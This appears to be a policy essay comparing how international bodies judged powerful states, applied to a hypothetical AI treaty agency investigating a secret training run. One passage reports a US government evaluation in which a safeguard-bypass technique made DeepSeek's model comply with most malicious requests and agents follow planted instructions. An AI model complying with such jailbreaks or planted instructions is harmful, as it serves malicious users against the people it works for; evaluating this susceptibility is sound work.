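FIDH's *UN Human Rights Council voted against debate on human rights violations* (2022) lists the 19 members that voted against the debate. They include Indonesia, Pakistan, Qatar and Senegal, which all have Muslim majorities, and China, which could vote on whether to discuss its own conduct. Ukraine abstained but later declared its support, which would have made the result 19 to 18 against (Human Rights Watch, 2022). Even if China had also been barred from voting, the motion would have failed on an 18 to 18 tie.

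The assessment does not seem to have changed much in Xinjiang. In August 2024, the office said many of the laws and policies it had criticised were still in place. WorldECR reported that observers expected the assessment to strengthen calls for limits on imports from the region, and in 2024 the European Union banned goods made with forced labour. But the United States had begun enforcing its own ban on Xinjiang goods two months before the assessment, so it is hard to say how much difference the UN staff made.

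### The IMF and China's currency

The IMF's founding agreement forbids members to manipulate their exchange rates to gain an unfair advantage in trade. A government can do this by keeping its currency artificially cheap, which makes its exports cheaper. In the 2000s, American politicians accused China of doing this with the renminbi.

IMF staff normally review each member's economy once a year, and the Executive Board then discusses their report. Until 2007 staff had no clear test for currency manipulation. They proposed one in the IMF's *Review of the 1977 Decision* (2007) on 22 May, and on 15 June the Board adopted a new decision that tied manipulation to "fundamental exchange rate misalignment". This meant roughly that a currency's value was far from what the country's economic circumstances would justify. Staff would judge whether a currency was misaligned. As Third World Network, a group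 critical of the decision, explained, a breach also required that the government had deliberately pursued the misalignment to increase its net exports.

Developing countries had seen the danger and won two protections, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Heated exchanges over exchange rates* (2007). The IMF had to presume that members were following the rules, and it had to give them "the benefit of any reasonable doubt", including about whether their exchange rates were misaligned. The decision also gave the staff competing aims. In its announcement, the IMF asked for candour and even-handedness, but also stressed dialogue, persuasion and the "collaborative nature of surveillance".

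The staff never officially found the renminbi fundamentally misaligned. In October 2006, under the old rules, the IMF had published a review of China that gave the views of both the staff and the Chinese authorities, and it later presented that review as an example of good practice. The reviews then stopped, and almost three years passed between one Board discussion of China and the next. City A.M.'s *IMF to begin discussions on its delayed review of China’s economy* reports that China had blocked its review since 2007 because it saw the new rule as an American ploy to enlist the IMF in the campaign for a stronger renminbi.

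China had less than 4 per cent of the votes at the IMF, too few to veto anything. But a review depends on meetings with a country's officials, and the IMF publishes the result only if the country agrees. The Board chose not to go ahead with the evidence the staff already had, although it could have.

In June 2009 the IMF told its staff to stop using the label. City A.M. described this as a move widely seen as an attempt to mend relations with China. The Board took up the delayed review a few weeks later. In its revised guidance, the IMF still described the 2007 decision as a landmark that would promote candour.

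The retreat has less embarrassing explanations. IMF economists estimated misalignment with three methods, which could give quite different answers for the same currency, much like METR's three treatments of cheating. A label that depends on the method is a poor basis for accusing a government. The IMF was also raising money to deal with the financial crisis, and in September 2009 China agreed to buy up to $50 billion of its notes. No evidence shows that the money and the label were connected, but staff choosing words that summer would have known about both.

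Dropping the label gave the staff back some of their freedom. Their 2010 report called the renminbi substantially undervalued, which is nearly the same judgement, and China let them publish it. The earlier phrase was dangerous because the 2007 decision had made it a step towards a verdict of manipulation, while the new wording had no such legal meaning. The IMF has still never found that a member has manipulated its currency. The renminbi rose by about a fifth against the dollar between 2005 and 2008, mostly while China was refusing to be reviewed, and in 2015 the staff announced that it was no longer undervalued.

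### The World Trade Organization, rare earths and steel

The World Trade Organization (WTO) comes closest to a court that can rule against a great power. When one member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of three specialists decides the case. Until 2019, the loser could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven judges serving four-year terms. A ruling takes effect unless every member objects, including the winner, so the losing state can't block it by voting. If the losing state doesn't comply, the winner can get permission to raise tariffs against it.

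Members have used this procedure against the United States about 150 times and against China about 50 times. In March 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan complained about China's limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. At the time, China produced more than 90 per cent of the world's supply. It argued that it was conserving a scarce resource, but the panel found that the limits favoured Chinese manufacturers. China appealed and lost, and the ruling took effect in August 2014, 29 months after the complaint.

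China disliked the result but complied, dropping the export quotas in January 2015 and the export taxes that May. This was a small sacrifice, because Chinese exporters had often not used up their quotas in the preceding years. China obeyed the ruling for ten years. Then, in April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring licences to export several rare earths. It cited national security, a different legal basis for much the same kind of pressure.

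The United States has obeyed WTO rulings too. In 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared to tax about $2.2 billion of American goods, many of them from states that mattered in the next election. Bush lifted the tariffs within a month. In a dispute over cotton subsidies, the United States instead paid Brazil $147 million a year at first, and then $300 million in 2014 to settle the case.

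In March 2018, President Donald Trump imposed new tariffs on steel and aluminium, citing national security. China complained in April, and Norway, Switzerland and Turkey also brought cases. The United States argued that only it could judge its security needs. In December 2022, 56 months after China's complaint, the panels ruled that there had been no war or comparable emergency to justify the tariffs. President Joe Biden's trade officials rejected the rulings the same day and announced that the tariffs would stay. In June 2025, Trump, back in office, doubled the tariff on most steel to 50 per cent.

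The United States appealed the ruling to the Appellate Body, which no longer had any judges, so no threat like the European one of 2003 followed. Appointing a judge takes consensus, and the United States had blocked every appointment since 2017. By December 2019, too few judges were left to hear a case. A ruling does not take effect while it is under appeal, so an appeal that nobody can hear suspends it indefinitely.

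This grew out of a serious complaint. American governments of both parties believed that the judges had invented obligations members never accepted and had ignored deadlines. Some other members agreed with parts of this criticism but preferred to reform the court rather than let it stop functioning.

China, like the United States, has not always complied with WTO rulings. In August 2023 a panel ruled against the tariffs that China had imposed in response to American tariffs on steel. China had criticised the United States for disabling the WTO's appeals court, but the following month it appealed to that court, which still had no judges to hear the case. Both countries complied more readily when the rules gave them no way to avoid a ruling.

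### The aviation council and Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed forces were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board died. A year later Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution to create an international tribunal for the case.

Russia had no veto at ICAO. Under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, the civil aviation treaty that ICAO administers, its council decides disputes that the parties cannot settle by negotiation, and a state may not vote on a dispute it is part of. Australia and the Netherlands filed their complaint in March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the council later that year.

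The council held hearings over several sessions. Russia took part until June 2024, when it left and denied that the council had jurisdiction, according to Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing* (2025). On 12 May 2025, 38 months after the complaint and almost 11 years after the attack, the council found that Russia had broken the rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. ICAO said this was its first decision on the merits of a dispute between members. A large majority voted in favour, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025). On 30 June the council issued its reasons. Australia's foreign minister, quoted in Australian Aviation's *Russia ordered to pay reparations for MH17 attack*, said it also ordered Russia to negotiate full reparations.

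Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025. Its main argument, according to the American Society of International Law, is that the Convention does not apply in armed conflict, so the council had no power to decide. In case that argument fails, Russia also disputes the standard of proof, the handling of the evidence and the attribution of the attack.

The argument about armed conflict rests on Article 89, which preserves states' "freedom of action" in war. The council answered that military operations are exempt only if they respect the UN Charter or the laws of war. In *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, Pezzano (2026) goes further and argues that a state that starts an illegal war can't use it to escape its treaty obligations. He admits this would be hard to apply here, because no authoritative body has determined that Russia was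 the aggressor in eastern Ukraine as early as 2014.

Russia's foreign ministry also objected to the council itself, complaining that its members "aren't independent justices or arbitrators" but represent governments, according to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*. It also complained that the council had relied on an investigation by hostile countries instead of conducting its own. Both descriptions are largely accurate. The evidence came mainly from Dutch investigators and a joint team from five countries, and ICAO's staff did not repeat the work. But a Dutch court had tested much of this evidence in a criminal trial, convicting three men and acquitting a fourth, and the European Court of Human Rights also found Russia responsible in 2025, as the Government of the Netherlands' *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026) notes. Russia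 had also helped to prevent the creation of an independent tribunal, which it might have preferred to the council.

The appeal has suspended the decision, as Article 86 requires. Russia filed its main written argument on 29 June 2026. In early November its foreign ministry confirmed that the decision was frozen and that the court was considering the merits, according to *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ. If Russia loses and still refuses to comply, the Convention requires the full membership to suspend Russia's vote.

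Russia has acted as though it still cares about the organisation. In autumn 2025, it tried to win back its council seat and got 87 of the 93 votes it needed, according to Gulf Daily News' *Moscow fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke*. Many governments were evidently willing to seat a state that the council had just found responsible for killing 298 people.

### The nerve agent in Salisbury

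On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, and accused Russia.

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can ask the OPCW's staff for technical help on its own territory. Britain did so, and the staff could act without a vote or Russia's cooperation. They collected samples from the victims and the site and sent them to outside laboratories. On 12 April, 39 days after the attack, they confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and noted its high purity. They named the chemical only in a confidential version of their report for member states, not in the public summary. They named no culprit in either version, because Britain hadn't asked them to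 and they had no mandate to look for one.

Russia denied involvement and proposed a joint investigation with Britain, but the OPCW's Executive Council rejected the proposal by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, then claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found a different poison, BZ. Because the OPCW's staff had made such a narrow claim, the organization was able to answer him with a single fact: the staff had put a chemical used to make BZ into a control sample to check the laboratory's work.

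The staff's finding made the main penalty easier to defend but didn't cause it, because more than 20 countries had already expelled over 150 Russian diplomats. In June 2018, members let the staff name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In November 2019, they added Novichok agents to the Convention's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, with Russia's agreement. But in 2020 the opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in Russia, and OPCW tests found a nerve agent of the same type. In December 2025, more than seven years after the Salisbury attack, a British public inquiry concluded that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised it.

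### What decided whether a finding appeared

| Case | Who had authority | What they found | Time taken | How the state reacted | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | UN human rights office | Serious violations, possibly crimes against humanity | Almost 4 years from the request for access | China rejected the report and lobbied against a debate | No clear change in Xinjiang |
| China's currency | IMF staff, then the Executive Board | No official finding | Almost 3 years without a completed review | China blocked its reviews | The IMF dropped the label |
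| WTO: rare earths | Panel, then Appellate Body | China's export limits broke the rules | 29 months from complaint | China appealed, lost and complied | Limits gone by May 2015, export licences from 2025 |
| WTO: steel | Panels | American tariffs broke the rules | 56 months from complaint | The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to an empty court | Tariffs stayed and later rose |
| Flight MH17 | Council of governments | Russia broke the ban on attacking civil aircraft | 38 months from complaint | Russia walked out, then appealed | Decision suspended |
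| Salisbury | OPCW staff, at Britain's request | Identity of the nerve agent, no culprit | 39 days | Russia disputed the result | Novichok agents added to the control list |

The judges' independence explains less than one might expect. ICAO's council of diplomats made the plainest accusation in the table, against Russia, while the IMF's professional economists never officially made theirs. But an earlier ICAO case suggests that the council's accusation may not have taken much courage. In July 1988 an American warship in the Persian Gulf mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. The council, on which the United States had a seat, deplored the incident the following March but did not find the United States in breach. The cases differ, since the ban on attacking civil aircraft was not yet in force as a treaty rule and the United States had admitted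 firing the missile. Still, Russia in 2025 was isolated and had no seat, which must have made it easier to vote against.

Staff independence clearly mattered in the Xinjiang case. The Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against even discussing Bachelet's report, so she probably could not have published it if she had needed the Council's permission. She also published when she was not seeking a second term, which is probably not a coincidence.

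The lack of a veto explains the outcomes better. Russia couldn't vote on MH17, the losing side couldn't block a WTO panel, and nobody had to approve the reports on Xinjiang or Salisbury. But the IMF case shows that a state can stop a finding without formal power to do so, if the institution needs something that only the state can provide. China gave the IMF its cooperation and later some money. The WHO also needed something from China in January 2020, which was consent to enter Wuhan. The Salisbury investigation went quickly because all the evidence was in the country that wanted it investigated.

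How much a finding implied also mattered. OPCW staff identified a chemical in 39 days, but IMF staff could not call a currency misaligned without seeming to open a case against the country. A secretariat is probably more willing to state a technical conclusion that does not automatically lead to a verdict against a state.

### What decided whether a government obeyed

Of the rulings in the table, only the one on rare earths led the accused state to comply. Outside the table, the United States also complied with a ruling on steel in 2003. The WTO issued both rulings when its appeals court worked, and both states complied after a credible threat of tariffs from the winners. China and the United States also had an interest in the system as a whole. China's growth depended on exports, so it wanted other countries to obey WTO rulings too, and both governments regularly brought cases of their own.

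That interest can fade, and by 2017 American officials had come to see the court as a worse problem than the foreign trade practices it could punish. They could disable it without leaving the WTO by withholding consent to new judges. The countries that won the 2022 steel cases therefore had no legal route to the tariffs that had worked in 2003.

The accused side can also retaliate. China could influence a vote because developing countries were afraid of losing its investments. Russia had much less to offer or withhold in 2025, which may explain the large majority against it at ICAO better than the strength of the evidence does. Neither country needed to threaten the staff, because it could pressure the governments that would vote next.

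A simpler explanation for most of this could be that governments obey rulings on trade and refuse them on security, however the institution is designed. A government that gives up an export quota loses some money and a little pride. Closing detention camps, or accepting blame for 298 deaths, would mean admitting a grave wrong and perhaps changing a policy that the leadership considers vital to its security. The 2022 steel rulings fit this explanation, because the United States had declared the trade dispute a matter of security. Five cases are too few to tell the explanations apart, especially since the body with the best enforcement also dealt with the least sensitive subjects.

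Findings that the accused state ignored still had some use. The report on Xinjiang gave importers and legislators a UN document to cite, and the Salisbury finding helped members agree to control a new class of weapon. Such findings worked mainly by changing what other governments could justify. An accused state will almost never confess, but a secretariat may persuade states that have not yet taken sides.

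### The cases that nobody brought

The table's five cases include only those that somebody started. A finding that staff considered and abandoned, or a complaint that a small country decided not to file, would normally leave no trace. The table therefore almost certainly makes international bodies look more willing to judge a great power than they are.

Suppose a body reaches an official finding in four out of five public cases, a rate of 80 per cent. If two more cases were dropped before becoming public for each one that did, the true rate is 4 out of 15, or about 27 per cent. The dropped cases are also likely to be the ones against the most powerful states, or those where the evidence was hardest to get.

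There are signs that states hold back or weaken some complaints. Alshamsi and Sipos, who studied ICAO's disputes, note that members have rarely used its procedure in 80 years, and take this as a sign that states do not welcome it. The conduct of airlines and armies has surely given states grounds for more complaints than they brought. In June 2020, after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis, African governments drafted a resolution asking the Human Rights Council for an international inquiry into racism in the United States. The United States and its allies objected, and the final text asked only for a general report on racism by police, without an inquiry into any one country. The sponsors of the Xinjiang motion likewise asked only for a debate, presumably because they doubted they could win more. After losing that vote, they did not bring the motion back at the next session.

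An agency could make such retreats visible by requiring its staff to log every suspected violation as soon as it arises, and to record who closed each file and why. A reviewer who does not answer to the director-general could read the log each year and publish the number of files opened and closed for each country. Staff could still leave a suspected violation out of the log, but that would be harder when an automatic system, such as a monitor of chip or electricity use, had flagged it.

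## Whether an AI secretariat could find the United States or China in breach

For a finding against the United States or China to be credible, the staff would have to be willing to issue it, other governments would have to believe it, and the accused government would have to change what it was doing. An institution can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. The UN human rights office, for example, published its conclusions on Xinjiang, but they had no clear effect there.

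To apply the tests to a particular case, suppose that the United States and China have joined a treaty banning training runs above 10^24 operations, and that inspectors suspect a company in one of them of secretly completing a run of 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues give the same figure for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. The suspected run would be small by the standards of today's leading developers, but three times the limit.

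### What the inspectors could know

DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 chips in less than two months. If the suspected company had 2,000 chips, each performing 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it would need

3 × 10^24 ÷ (2,000 × 5 × 10^14) = 3 × 10^6 seconds, or about 35 days.

A site of this size might escape notice. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with 10,000 advanced chips, but are unsure about those with 1,000. Their proposed agreement would require each country to update its register of chips only every 90 days, so the whole run could take place between two updates.

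The first clue might be a manufacturer's sales records listing 2,000 chips that appear in no register. The records would show how much computing the owner could have done, but not how much it did. The 2,000 chips could perform about 5.9 × 10^24 operations in 35 days at the full rated speed of Nvidia's H100. If they averaged less than 17 per cent of that speed, the total would stay below the limit. DeepSeek's own figures imply about 30 per cent, so 17 per cent would be low for a serious training run but normal for chips that were idle much of the time.

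Who keeps the records also matters. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Beijing, which claims Taiwan as its own territory, could reject their records as coming from hostile sources. China also has its own chip makers, and the agency would depend mostly on China for records of their products, even when China was the country under suspicion.

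| Evidence | What it could establish | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and electricity records | The site had enough capacity and ran hard for 35 days | The chips were serving customers or forecasting the weather |
| Inspection | How many chips there are, how the operator connected them, and what remains in the logs | Military secrets prevent full access |
| National intelligence | Messages, purchases or a copy of the model | A rival forged it |
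| Whistleblower | What the run was for and who knew about it | The witness is a disgruntled employee or a spy |

An inspection could help show whether a site is training models or running finished ones for customers. Training needs much faster connections between chips, so an operator who had installed them would struggle to claim that the site only served customers. But the agreement by Scher and colleagues gives foreign inspectors less physical access to facilities that are sensitive for national security, so the accused government would have a good reason to describe the site as military.

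International agencies have used national intelligence before. In February 1993, IAEA officials showed the agency's board American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, and the board backed their demand to inspect the sites. In March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, which Washington had given to his staff, were not authentic. The United States invaded Iraq anyway. But a secretariat that has publicly rejected a powerful member's evidence is much easier to believe when it accepts such evidence.

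Whistleblowers could supply evidence that is missing from the records. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research their agreement restricts, so somebody on the company's team would probably know that the run was illegal. An American engineer could go to a journalist or a member of Congress, but a Chinese engineer who gave foreign inspectors the same information might be charged with espionage. The agency would therefore probably hear about more violations in the United States, and American officials could fairly object if anyone used the number of reports to judge which country cheated more.

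Several weak pieces of evidence can make a strong case if they are independent. Suppose that the inspectors start with a 10 per cent suspicion, or odds of 1 to 9. The missing chips are three times as likely if the company is guilty, a satellite's heat readings four times as likely, and an insider's report five times. The odds become

(1 ÷ 9) × 3 × 4 × 5 ≈ 6.7 to 1,

or about 87 per cent. Now suppose that there were no heat readings, and that an intelligence service had merely repeated what the same insider told it. The factor of four disappears, and the probability falls to about 63 per cent. Intelligence services rarely reveal their sources, so the agency's staff might not know which figure was right.

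### The denial and the votes

The accused government would probably first deny that any training took place. The agency would then want a challenge inspection. Under the MIRI agreement, the accused government could block both the inspection and a verdict against itself. With only the United States and China on the council, even a perfect case would end in a one-to-one vote.

The Director-General could still publish the evidence, but this would mainly inform the rest of the world, since the other power would already have it.

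Under the book's treaty, the accused has one of the council's 15 votes and no veto, so the result would depend on how many other members sided with it. Judging by two earlier votes, that number could vary widely. If the council split in the same proportions as the IAEA's Board did over Iran in June 2025, about nine members would vote for a finding of breach and one against, with five abstentions. If it split as the Human Rights Council did over whether to hold a debate on Xinjiang, about five would vote for a finding and six against, with four abstentions.

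The motion would pass in the first case and fail in the second. If two of the four abstainers in the second case voted for it instead, it would pass by seven votes to six, unless the treaty required a majority of all 15 members, which the draft leaves unclear. Neither human rights vote is a close parallel, since many governments dislike scrutiny of anyone's human rights record. But the evidence about Xinjiang was not obviously weaker than the evidence about Iran, and China had much more to offer the voting governments.

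The agency could improve its chances by accusing the state of a breach that is easier to prove. It may never be able to prove what 2,000 chips computed over 35 days, but it could prove that they were missing from the register and that the government had refused an approved inspection. Under both drafts, failing to declare the chips or admit inspectors is itself a breach. A finding on those grounds would sound less dramatic than an accusation of secret training, but the staff could fully defend it.

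### When a company breaks the rule

The treaty would bind governments, but a company would probably have carried out the training run. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs and of private actors that follow its instructions or act under its direction or control. Under those rules, it would not be responsible for the conduct of a company that trained a model for profit without telling the government. The government might still have broken its own promise to stop such runs.

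Whether a government has broken that promise could depend heavily on the verb. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, Article I obliges each country to prohibit and prevent development towards superintelligence, while Article IV obliges it not to "permit" runs above the limit. A government that knew nothing about the run arguably did not permit it, but it clearly failed to prevent it.

International judges tend to treat a duty to prevent as a duty to make a serious effort. In 2007 the International Court of Justice ruled that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had broken its duty to prevent it, because Serbia did not use its influence over the killers. By the same reasoning, an AI agency would have to show what the accused government knew and what it could have done. That evidence is in ministries, and no draft treaty sends inspectors there.

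A finding about the company avoids this problem, because the staff need to establish only what the chips did. The government can accept the finding, punish the company and say that its own laws worked. If it does nothing after the staff send it dated evidence, it cannot plead ignorance of a run that it has a duty to halt. If it protects the company, the government is itself in breach, and the dated evidence helps to prove it.

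China once responded to evidence of this kind. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, had been rising since 2012, although every country was supposed to have stopped making it by 2010. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using it to make foam. In 2019 scientists used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. Chinese officials disputed the quantities but closed illegal production sites, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level. The members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that bans the gas, never formally found China in breach.

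This is probably the most encouraging precedent for an AI agency, but it was also a fairly easy case. The culprits were mostly small factories that Beijing had no reason to protect, and the gas drifted to monitors outside the country. An AI training run emits nothing comparable that monitors abroad could detect, and the government might regard the company as vital to its security.

### How the two governments could push back

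Before accusing either country, the staff would have to consider how that country might retaliate against the agency. Both have put pressure on international bodies before.

| Means of pressure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Left the World Health Organization in January 2026 without paying about $260 million in dues | Pledged $500 million to the same organisation in May 2025, while the Americans were leaving |
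| Appointments | Led the campaign that removed the OPCW's first Director-General in 2002 | Can veto any candidate for UN Secretary-General, as the United States can |
| Access | Stayed away from the UN's review of its human rights record in November 2025 | Had still not given WHO advisers the early Covid-19 data they wanted by June 2025 |
| Withdrawal | Announced in January 2026 that it would leave 66 international organisations | Refused to take part in the South China Sea arbitration and rejected the award in 2016 |
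| Sanctions and trade | Sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors of the International Criminal Court in 2025 | Threatened countermeasures over American chip controls in November 2026 |

Withholding money would be an especially strong form of pressure under the MIRI agreement, because only council members fund the agency. If the United States and China split the cost equally, either could halve the budget by refusing to pay. The WHO, which had many other contributors, still had to cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

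Member states can put pressure on a secretariat by targeting its head. In 2002 the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani, was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention while the United States was preparing its case against Saddam Hussein. It accused him of mismanagement and threatened to withhold its dues. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back.

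An official may also want another job. In November 2025, Argentina nominated Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, to be the next UN Secretary-General, a post for which either the United States or China could veto him. Nobody has shown that his candidacy affected his work. An AI agency could avoid such doubts by giving its head one long term and barring them from other international posts for a few years after it ends, although some of the best candidates might then decline the job.

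Sanctions can target any member of the staff. American sanctions against the International Criminal Court freeze any assets that the sanctioned officials have in the United States and discourage banks elsewhere from serving them. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the court's chief prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court itself. An AI secretariat would need large amounts of computing power to test models and would probably rent it from American companies. If sanctions cut off that supply, the secretariat could be unable to run the tests it needed for its next finding.

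Either country could also punish the governments that voted against it. *The Straits Times*' "Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row" reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026. A smaller country that needed these minerals would have reason to abstain from a vote on whether China had broken the rules.

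The United States or China might also drop a justified accusation in exchange for concessions elsewhere. In April 2018, the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that had broken a settlement over sanctions violations. Trump intervened on ZTE's behalf the following month, during trade talks with Xi, and in July the department lifted the ban after ZTE had paid a large fine. The two countries' current trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If Washington dropped an accusation about a secret training run during such talks, other countries could not tell whether it had done so because the evidence was weak or because China had bought more soybeans. The agency's staff have no trade deals to negotiate, which is a good reason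 to let them publish the technical conclusion themselves.

Staff with a secure budget would probably be willing to report that a company had exceeded the limit, especially if the treaty set a deadline for publication. But given this record, I would be surprised if many directors-general accused the US or Chinese government of lying.

### Whose inspectors other countries would believe

Publishing a finding of breach would achieve little if other governments saw the agency as a tool of the accused country's rival. Who carries out the inspections may affect whether they see it that way. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties used their own inspectors in 95 per cent of cases and an international institution's in 4.9 per cent. In treaties among several countries, an international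 institution provided the inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that two countries can manage mutual inspections, but hundreds of such arrangements would be hard to coordinate. They also argue that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. The first explanation fits the figures well. The second is plausible, but a count of who carried out inspections cannot show whether anybody believed the findings. Even among the multilateral mechanisms, slightly less than half used inspectors provided by international institutions.

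The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose combines the two models. It would be open to every country, but the United States and China would verify each other's compliance. Washington and Moscow used mutual inspection to police the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left it, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

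Mutual verification can satisfy two rivals without persuading other countries. In July 2014, years after inspections under the missile treaty had ended, the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile. Russia denied the charge, and the United States was reluctant to publish the intelligence behind it. America's NATO allies did not jointly declare Russia in violation until December 2018. If close allies took more than four years to endorse an American accusation, an unaligned country could take much longer to accept one against China. Russia never gave up the missile, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

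The US government has already judged Chinese AI models, and the response suggests how others might receive such a finding. On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Software agents built on it were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they processed.

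Another laboratory could check those technical results. But CAISI also counted how often the models repeated what it considered misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, called it a political attack and pointed out that CAISI had found no hidden code or theft of data. Lutnick had made it easy for sceptics to ignore the figures, even though Hartford's objection did not refute them.

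DeepSeek's researchers had published a milder assessment in *Nature* two weeks earlier. They rated the safety of their R1 model as moderate, similar to that of an American model from May 2024, and better once they added the company's own filters. They also acknowledged that users could get around its safeguards. The disagreement came partly from the choice of comparison and partly from whether the filters counted, so it could have arisen without either laboratory making a mistake.

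CAISI has since tested other Chinese models, and described Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American ones. The US government had less reason to invent praise for a Chinese model than criticism, so a suspicious reader may find the praise more convincing. An international secretariat would have a further advantage if it ran the same tests on American and Chinese models and published all the results, including those that embarrassed its largest contributor.

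Other governments would probably believe the staff about the 2,000 chips if they could examine the records themselves. They would have much less reason to believe the staff if the case rested on intelligence that came from the accused country's rival and that only the Director-General had seen.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to

Neither government has offered to let international staff judge its compliance. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (News, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). But he does not seem to object to all verification. In his 2025 speech to the General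 Assembly, he proposed using AI to help verify the ban on biological weapons.

China is much keener on an international body, but has not proposed one that would inspect data centres. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to host in Shanghai. The action plan published with the proposal stressed common standards, respect for sovereignty and help for developing countries. Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Pacific leaders that November. Such an organisation could give China influence over the rules without giving anyone the power to find China in breach of them. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the two countries as moving further apart after that summer's meetings.

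OpenAI takes a position between the two, supporting an international body led by the United States with China as a member. This would include both countries whose companies matter most, and Washington might accept it more readily than a body run by the UN. But Beijing would have good reason to expect the body to treat Chinese companies as Lutnick treated DeepSeek. OpenAI would also be among the companies inspected, so it would have an interest in its own government being in charge.

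The two governments have been willing to talk. In September, the White House announced that a new dialogue on AI would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing welcomed it as an "important pathway" for advancing the technology (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

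Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi also called for joint work to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither side can check these commitments. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

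The incident channel might still do some of what a finding is meant to do. In the case of the secret run, the government that noticed the missing chips could privately tell the other, which could then stop the company and seize the hardware without admitting anything in public. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, 2,000 chips would cost about $62 million, a small loss for either country. The government would find it harder to give up the model if it was better than anything its rival had, and a private warning carries no penalty for keeping it.

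A public finding would add some pressure by giving other countries grounds to restrict trade with the company. But few of them could do enough economic damage for the United States or China to notice, and the only one that certainly could is the accused country's rival, which might have restricted trade without waiting for the agency. The staff would therefore have the best chance of changing conduct when the accused government had little interest in protecting the company.

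Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then the two must agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. Until they have such rules, a government that denies knowing about a secret training run may be telling the truth.
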